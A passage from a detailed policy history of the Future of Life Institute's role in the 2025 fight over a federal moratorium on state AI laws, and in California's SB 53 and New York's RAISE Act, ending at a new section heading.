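- a whistleblower program, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical security incidents

The first of these was a pause on uncontrollable AI, which FLI called a moratorium. Two months later, House Republicans used the same word for their proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. FLI left out two of its main requests from June 2024, licenses for releasing advanced models and strict liability. But a pause on uncontrollable AI is at least as strict as a license, so FLI had changed its wording more than its aims.

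Some of the new vocabulary fit poorly with FLI's aims. Van Beek asked for tough antitrust enforcement partly because he thought consolidation made losing control of AI more likely. That suited Republican hostility to Big Tech, but FLI usually blamed the danger on companies racing each other, and breaking up the industry could increase the number of competitors. He also wanted whistleblowers to report "engineered social agendas" along with signs that a company was losing control of its AI. Complaints about chatbots' politics could easily take up such a program's time.

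FLI also appealed to religious conservatives. Van Beek proposed a council of religious leaders, run jointly by the White House's faith and science offices, to advise on the ethics of AI. In May a group of Christian leaders, including the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump with a similar suggestion. They supported AI that cures diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to the Future of Life Institute's *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!*. FLI publicized the letter without saying whether it had helped organize it. The letter's wording is very close to FLI's own, and FLI runs a project that helps religious groups voice concerns about AI.

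Van Beek's submission did not mention state laws, which was a missed opportunity because companies were using the same consultation to ask the White House to override those laws. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, told a meeting of AI researchers that many of the companies' submissions contained warnings of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which he said was code for states taking action of their own.

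### What the House passed

On May 11, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Center for American Progress reported that the committee approved it three days later. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025).

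The moratorium was in section 43201(c). Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* quotes the wording the House passed. For ten years, no state or local government could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban was on enforcement, it also covered laws already in force. That made it worse, from FLI's point of view, than a ban on passing AI laws, which is how FLI described it to its readers.

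"Automated decision system" meant any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. This broad definition would cover a landlord's tenant-screening score and even a credit score from an ordinary statistical model not usually called AI.

The House exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology. Supporters emphasized the last exemption. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI (*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). Opponents called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" in a letter to the House (NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). That was an exaggeration, since someone cheated by a company's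 chatbot could still have sued under an ordinary fraud law. But the exemption for general laws did not protect AI-specific laws written because ordinary law had not been enough.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force. At an event with two senators, state attorneys general discussed Washington's law against deceptive AI in elections and a Utah law on companies that use AI to deal with consumers in high-risk situations, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sorted state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. ARI put the risk at medium to high for laws on children's online safety, consumer protection and transparency, and its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a regulatory vacuum in several fields at once.

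FLI had a more specific interest in the moratorium because California and New York were both considering frontier-model bills that summer, and it would have barred them from enforcing any such law until 2035.

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argued that the ban was also unconstitutional because it would have stopped states from making rules for their own courts and elections. Her objection has merit when a state is telling its own judges how to use AI. It is weaker for laws that regulate companies, since Congress has often barred states from regulating an industry, as it did with airlines in 1978.

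### The case for a moratorium

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the usual argument for the moratorium when he said, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states" (Fortune, 2025). AI products cross state borders, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that supports rapid AI development, wrote to the Senate that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states, and that developers and users might have to follow conflicting rules in each state. The group argued that a temporary halt would give Congress "breathing room" to write national standards while general laws on consumer protection and civil rights stayed in force.

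The figure of a thousand bills overstates the burden on companies, because most bills fail and different rules need not conflict. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest, as carmakers have done with California's emissions standards. The main cost is having lawyers check small differences in definitions, deadlines and paperwork state by state.

FLI mostly answered by questioning the companies' motives. Brakel said they wanted to stop any meaningful action by the states, as could be expected of firms acting for their shareholders. He may well have been right, but their complaint about paperwork could still be accurate. FLI had a better argument available. The newsletter in which it first criticized the moratorium also praised the European Union's code of practice for AI developers because it would "harmonize a patchwork of AI rules" across member states. Unlike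 the European code, the House proposal would have set aside state rules without providing common ones. FLI had asked Congress for national rules in 2023 and 2024, so it was objecting to the lack of a federal standard.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made that case more clearly than FLI did. In an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and wrote that, without a federal plan, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on.

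Supporters of the moratorium often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. Congress extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The precedent shows that a moratorium on state action can work, but Alvarez pointed out that it dealt with one well-defined activity. The precedent also suggests that once Congress has stopped the states from acting, it may feel little pressure to do anything else.

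The argument about small firms was stronger. Some small AI companies had told the White House that they struggled with the cost and complexity of different state laws, and Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, conceded that their concerns might have some basis. She replied that large companies would gain at least as much from it, which is probably true but doesn't address small firms' legal costs.

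The effect of state AI laws on startups depends on the law. The frontier-model bills FLI supported would have cost a startup almost nothing directly. Laws on hiring software or tenant screening affect small companies, including those that only use AI built by others. Congress could have helped those companies with a narrower bill, for example by setting common definitions or exempting firms below a certain size. The House moratorium made no such distinction and would have given the largest developers the same protection as a five-person startup.

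Supporters also said state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Brakel called this an exaggeration in which any government action amounts to surrender. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) called it a handy argument for winning subsidies as well as avoiding rules.

Neither reply addresses the possibility that a state law might slow down a leading developer, though in mid-2025 it was hard to name one that would. Laws against election deepfakes or undisclosed chatbots have almost no effect on how quickly a laboratory can train its next model. The frontier-model bills might have slowed training, but no state had enacted one. FLI's own proposal for competing with China was in Van Beek's March submission, where he asked the government to stop American companies from publishing their most powerful models for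 anyone to download. That would probably do more to keep the United States ahead of China than suspending Utah's consumer law, although it would hurt American developers who rely on open models.

### Tying the ban to broadband money

The House version could not pass the Senate unchanged. Under the Byrd rule, a bare ban on enforcing state laws would in practice have needed 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Even Moreno told Fortune he was unsure it could pass.

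Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version on June 5. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that pays states to extend internet service. To get around the Byrd rule, it made the ban, now called a "temporary pause", a condition of receiving the money. Cruz revised the text again after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, according to Alvarez, and the parliamentarian concluded that the revised text complied (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*).

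The solution let a state keep its AI laws by turning down the money. The final version reserved $25 million for negotiating bulk purchases of AI infrastructure, which left $475 million for the 56 states and territories in the program, or an average of about $8.5 million each. California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for that amount. If it refused, frontier developers would still have had to follow California's laws, and the patchwork of state laws would have remained.

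Opponents suspected, with some reason, that much more money was at stake. The text allowed the Commerce Department to take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted the new money and then broke the condition, and it did not clearly limit this to the new funds. By accepting $8.5 million, a state might therefore have put its original broadband grant at risk. Those grants averaged about $750 million. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a June 25 letter to senators from about 140 organizations, called the condition "budgetary blackmail". The threat could hardly have worked on a state that had refused the new money from the start, but a poor rural state might not have wanted to refuse any money.

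### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She had worked for years on children's online safety. Her state is home to Nashville's music industry and in 2024 passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices.

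During the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise, which the Congressional Record prints in full as amendment 2602. The amendment cut the moratorium to five years and named several kinds of state law that could be exempt, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

But the exemption covered only "generally applicable" laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law written to stop AI voice cloning applies mainly to AI by design, so it could easily fail both conditions. Each state would have had to argue in court that its law qualified, probably against companies with more lawyers.

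The new test also applied to common law, the judge-made rules on negligence, fraud and similar wrongs. An AI company facing an ordinary negligence claim could have argued that the claim burdened it too heavily. Calemine (2025), writing to senators for the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, thought covering common law made the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects websites from liability.

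Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She said in a statement that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She did not reject preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including Communist China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". He did not list the 17 Republican governors who had asked Congress to remove the moratorium.

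### The 99–1 vote

Cruz withdrew the compromise, leaving his original ten-year version in the bill. A motion by Blackburn and Cantwell to strike it was still pending. Cruz said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", so he suggested that the Senate approve the motion by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead.

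The 99–1 vote was therefore on amendment 2814, whose full text was "Strike section 40012". The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged the vote at 4:24 a.m. Senators never voted on the five-year compromise, or on whether federal law should override state AI laws in general.

By then, Cruz had little to gain by defending his own provision, and he voted to strike it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it, and at least four Republicans had said they were against it. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the vote might have been 50–50, and a tie would have left the provision in place. Once she changed sides, her colleagues could either join her or lose the vote, and few wanted opponents to run advertisements accusing them of siding with technology companies against children.

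Republicans also had a much larger bill to pass. The Senate approved it that afternoon by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the moratorium resolved an objection from some conservatives. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had said she would not vote for the final bill if it still contained the AI language. She had voted for the bill in May, when it passed by one vote, and later said she had not known the provision was there. The House approved the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

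Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, then voted against the whole bill.

Tegmark told Time that the "overwhelming rejection of this Big Tech power grab" showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) also describes the vote as a clear rejection. Alvarez instead thought the provision failed because of bad drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules, and that many of the 99 senators would happily support another version. Her reading fits the evidence better. The House had passed the moratorium six weeks earlier, Cruz promised to bring it back, and Republicans tried again in November through the annual defense bill, before Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. Tegmark was right that opposition came from both parties, but it was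 much smaller than the margin suggested.

### FLI's campaign

Before the Senate voted, FLI released a video advertisement about the dangers of federal preemption. Van Beek spoke to the Washington Post and told the Washington Reporter, a conservative outlet, that the plan was to "let the companies run wild". Tegmark discussed superintelligence on the Epoch Times' television channel. FLI's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) lists these efforts but does not give the advertisement's cost or audience.

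FLI signed one of the three main coalition letters, a June 30 letter in which more than 130 organizations objected to the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. The signers argued that the "undue burden" test would endanger the ELVIS Act and many child-safety laws, and that states with existing AI laws would turn the money down. FLI's name does not appear on the May 19 letter to the House or the June 25 letter to the Senate.

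The two earlier letters came mostly from unions, civil rights groups and progressive organizations such as the Southern Poverty Law Center. The June 30 letter also had conservative signers, including the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy. FLI may have preferred a letter with conservative signers while it was courting Republicans, or it may just have joined late.

Van Beek's best-known line was that if the moratorium passed, a Washington nail salon would have "more rules to follow than the AI companies". Taken literally, this is false, because AI companies have to obey laws on consumer protection, copyright, discrimination, privacy, employment, tax and exports, most of which the moratorium would not have affected. Van Beek had written in March that the principles of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, were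 "directly applicable" to AI.

States were also applying general laws to AI. Attorneys general in California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon had published guidance on how existing state law covered AI, and Texas was investigating the chatbot company Character.AI. A Senate Commerce Committee document lists 17 states whose privacy laws require some form of impact assessment that would extend to AI systems. In May, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law covering intimate deepfakes.

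Van Beek presumably meant rules made for the industry. A nail salon needs a license before it opens, trained technicians and hygiene inspections, while a company releasing a frontier model needed no license and faced no inspection. On that reading the comparison is fair, but it was already true before the moratorium was proposed. The moratorium would have kept it true for ten years by preventing states, at least those that accepted the money, from enforcing such rules.

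FLI also cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. In the survey, 59 percent of voters opposed the moratorium, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 52 percent said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill. FLI did not give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions.

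MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* quotes one question from the survey, also without the sample size. In that question, 81 percent agreed with a statement that advances in AI were exciting but also brought risks, and that, with AI moving so fast, it would be wrong to make states "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement was a slogan, and it mentioned neither conflicting state rules nor China. The 59 percent figure is more believable, although probably few voters had heard of the measure beforehand, as with SB 1047.

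### Who defeated the moratorium

The moratorium already had public opponents with far more influence over Republican senators than FLI had. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May that it would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms. A group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent a letter on June 3 (quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider). The 17 governors who opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, were a majority of the country's Republican governors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to many of Trump's supporters, objected that the moratorium would override state laws "with no federal safeguards to replace them" (Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*).

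A Republican senator can dismiss a letter from an AI safety group much more easily than one from their own state's Republican governor, especially when the governor is defending laws the state has already passed.

Other advocacy groups also did more of the organizing than FLI. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, ARI and others collected over 60,000 signatures (Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025)). ARI arranged a press conference on June 26 for Republican state legislators, including one from Tennessee, Blackburn's state (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium* (2025)). Parents whose children had died appealed directly to senators (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). Like FLI, the Alliance for Secure AI, another AI safety group,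 bought advertisements, starting a six-figure campaign in Washington on June 30, according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

The outcome depended heavily on Blackburn, so the people she listened to probably mattered most. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had appeared with her and Cantwell at a virtual press conference against the moratorium (Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*). Musicians and child-safety advocates had told her that the compromise would not protect the people she wanted to protect, and she gave nearly the same reason for withdrawing from it. Sanders credited her with "leading the charge".

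The June 30 letter is the best evidence that FLI contributed to the moratorium's defeat. It reached senators on the day Blackburn changed her mind, and its signers explained why the compromise would fail Tennessee's musicians. But FLI was one of more than 130 signers and not one of the four listed first (Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and ARI). Van Beek's connection to Thune might have helped in private, though Thune did not publicly oppose the moratorium. The moratorium would very likely have failed even without FLI.

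After the vote, FLI used its newsletter to thank the state lawmakers, the attorneys general, the governors, the child-safety coalition and a group of faith leaders. It listed its own advertisement and interviews further down, under updates.

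## 2025: frontier-model laws in California, New York and other states

When the US Senate struck the moratorium on July 1, 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, and California's was working on another, SB 53. Both became law that year. FLI supported both but played a minor part in each. The two laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and the RAISE Act lost its strongest provision after passing the legislature.

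### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The working group that Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, put some of its recommendations into law through SB 53. The staff analysis *SB 53* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor."

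Wiener narrowed the bill again before the final votes to satisfy opponents. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and protection for contractors who report dangers. He also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047. It backed SB 53 more firmly, writing that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. Such a law changes little at first, but Anthropic argued that without it, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programs.

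The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost, so falling computing prices will not shrink its coverage. The company must itself use or plan to use that much computation, which excludes a startup that lightly adapts someone else's model. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

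SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

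The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

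SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. This improves on voluntary commitments, which a company could quietly abandon. But the possibility of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its most powerful model to a foreign government without having to report it under SB 53. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that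 deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General or federal authorities if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal model.

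Only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting and publication rules, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold for that class must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the section on fines does not mention these smaller developers.

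The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test. They quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small companies can build risky models, and had given the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The criticism is fair, but acting on it would put the full duties on startups, an outcome the industry said in 2024 that it feared.

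### The RAISE Act as passed

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on June 12, 2025. Three days earlier, its Democratic sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had removed an outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections, but the bill was still closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used SB 1047's thresholds for a frontier model, which were more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. Distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The act's duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

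Before deploying a model, the developer had to publish a safety plan with sensitive details removed, and let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division see a fuller version on request. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Theft of a model counted as an incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

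The bill's most important provision barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban also covered a company's internal use of a model, except for development and testing. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

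### The objections to the RAISE Act

In May, eight organizations and one individual signed a joint letter against the bill. The signers, including NetChoice and the R Street Institute (2025), preferred industry best practices, safety research and enforcement of existing laws against misuse.

The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislative leaders two days before the vote. It argued that open-model developers cannot foresee or prevent what others do with their models, so the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It also complained that the limits on developers' responsibility rested on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably have foreseen a misuse.

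That last complaint is weak, because in negligence cases courts have asked what a defendant could reasonably foresee for more than a century. The bill also attributed harm by someone else to a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The alliance had a stronger case on open models, because the ban on unreasonable risk could have stopped the release of the most dangerous ones, as SB 1047 might have.

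The alliance also called the compute threshold arbitrary and already obsolete, since smaller models were catching up with larger ones. The distillation clause partly addressed this, because copying a frontier model's abilities is one of the main ways to make a small model strong. But the bill would not have covered a company that found a more efficient method of its own, and it had no procedure for updating the threshold.

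NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto. It argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, create liability for vaguely defined misuses, stifle innovation, and punish developers instead of the criminals who abuse their products. It also argued that forcing companies to publish safety plans unconstitutionally compels speech. NetChoice had some precedent for this objection, since in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with it against part of a California law that required online services to write reports on how their products might harm children. The constitutional objection also applies to SB 53.

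The sponsors mostly answered by stressing that the bill was modest. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), the senator compared safety plans to seatbelts and pointed out that many companies had already promised to write them. He also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. When Sam Altman complained that the world was not taking his warnings about such threats seriously, the sponsors replied that AI leaders were "making the case for us" (Gounardes, 2025, in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*).

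These are good reasons to require testing, but they don't define when a risk becomes unreasonable. The sponsors had a better answer to concerns about a patchwork of state laws. After Newsom signed SB 53, they argued that California and New York could together create a "de facto national standard", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*. Hochul then used the same idea against their bill, insisting that New York's law should match California's.

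### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill changing it, known as a chapter amendment. The legislature sent Hochul the RAISE Act on December 9. She reportedly threatened to veto it unless she could replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and she signed the bill on December 19.

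When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memo that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her objection was fair for the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, since the bill did not define such a risk. The legislature could have had a regulator define the term, but the amendment removed the ban.

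It also replaced the spending-based test with California's revenue-based test. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that an AI company can raise billions from investors while earning almost no revenue. Under the amended law, such a company could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework.

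The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. However, the amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's definition of an incident, which, unlike the original bill's, excludes theft without injury. New York developers will have to report faster than Californian ones, but about far fewer events than the original bill covered.

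The more significant gain was a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers. The office can write regulations and require additional reports. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and can be fined $1,000 a day if they don't. In 2023, FLI had asked for registration of large computing clusters and training runs, which would have given a regulator much more information than these statements.

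Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". He was probably right about the regulator's powers and the reporting deadline. California's law is stronger on whistleblowers, because New York's has no provision for them.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
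| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
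| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from some causes | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Before training; must amount to reasonable care | Published; no minimum standard | Before deployment, with appropriate safeguards | Published "in detail"; no minimum standard |
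| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees working on safety risks | None | None |
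| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, then replaced | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### FLI's part

Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Assembly committee's September analysis listed FLI among more than 50 registered supporters, along with Anthropic, labor unions and the University of California. FLI ran a full-page advertisement for SB 1047, but there is no known FLI memorandum, testimony or advertisement on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

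Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, welcomed SB 53 four days after Newsom signed it. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, called it "a landmark moment" and described the new protections as "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", including drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and sandwich shops. But a drug company needs federal approval before it can sell a new medicine, and a sandwich shop has to pass health inspections, while a frontier developer in California has to publish its own rules and follow them. It was odd for Kleinman to play down this difference, because FLI had spent two years explaining it to Congress.

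In the August 2025 issue of its newsletter, *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies*, FLI asked subscribers living in New York to send Hochul a message through an online form. The issue went to more than 44,000 subscribers worldwide, but FLI did not report how many New Yorkers sent a message.

FLI told its readers that the bill targeted only the largest developers, would require basic safety measures, and would ban any model that "could potentially kill or injure" over 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The first two claims are broadly accurate, but the third overstates the bill. For the ban to apply, the risk had to be unreasonable, the injuries had to be serious, and the harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a crime by a model acting on its own. Almost any general-purpose model could contribute to a billion dollars of damage, so FLI's description sounded closer to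 the ban that opponents were warning about.

FLI also left out distilled models. In principle, the bill could have covered a company that spent over $100 million on them, even if it never exceeded 10^26 operations in a single run.

Other supporters made larger mistakes. In a December letter to Hochul, hosted by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025), New York parents wrote that a company would have to hold back a model that encouraged self-harm in minors, but the bill contained no such rule.

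Some other states considered similar bills. Michigan's House Bill 4668, from Republican Sarah Lightner, would have required large developers to write safety protocols and test for dangerous capabilities. Its thresholds were $100 million a year for a company's foundation models and $5 million for an individual model. At a June 2025 hearing, lawmakers heard from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment and the Secure AI Project, according to a Michigan Advance report by Anna Liz Nichols that does not mention FLI.

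### The polls

FLI told its New York readers that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. The figure comes from a Beacon Research poll, which found 8 percent opposed. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), which reported the results on June 9, described the Act as requiring companies to test the most advanced systems for catastrophic risks, such as disruptions to the power grid, before release. Few people would object to such a requirement, and if the interviewers used similar words, the poll measured support for safety testing in general, without mentioning costs or the arguments against the bill.

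The survey also predates the final text, which the sponsors introduced on the day Shelter published the results. Shelter, who works for Beacon, called the result a "political opportunity", and his headline also reported a surge in Hochul's approval. He was clearly trying to persuade the governor as well as inform her.

Kleinman's figures are harder to assess. He wrote that 82 percent of Republicans agreed "there should be limits on what AI is allowed to do", and that more than 70 percent of voters supported government action to set safety standards. He did not give the pollster, the date or the questions. As he worded it, the first statement would be hard to disagree with, and a Republican who agreed might have had deepfakes or children's chatbots in mind. The figures are good evidence that Republican voters do not oppose AI rules on principle, but little evidence of what voters think of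 SB 53.

### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and outsiders still have little official evidence of how well it works. Incident reports, whistleblower complaints to the Attorney General and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will publish anonymized totals from January 2027. By then, the state's technology department must also recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which only the legislature can do.

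In New York, Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The original RAISE Act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it in December, so it may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendment postponed its start to January 1, 2027. New York's first annual report on incidents is due a year after that.

In May, Gounardes tried to regain some of what he had lost by introducing the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026). The bill would order the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It would let the state reject a weak framework, a power that neither law clearly provides, but would not restore the ban on releasing dangerous models. The bill was still in committee in early June.

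## November 2025 onward: the second attempt at preemption and what followed

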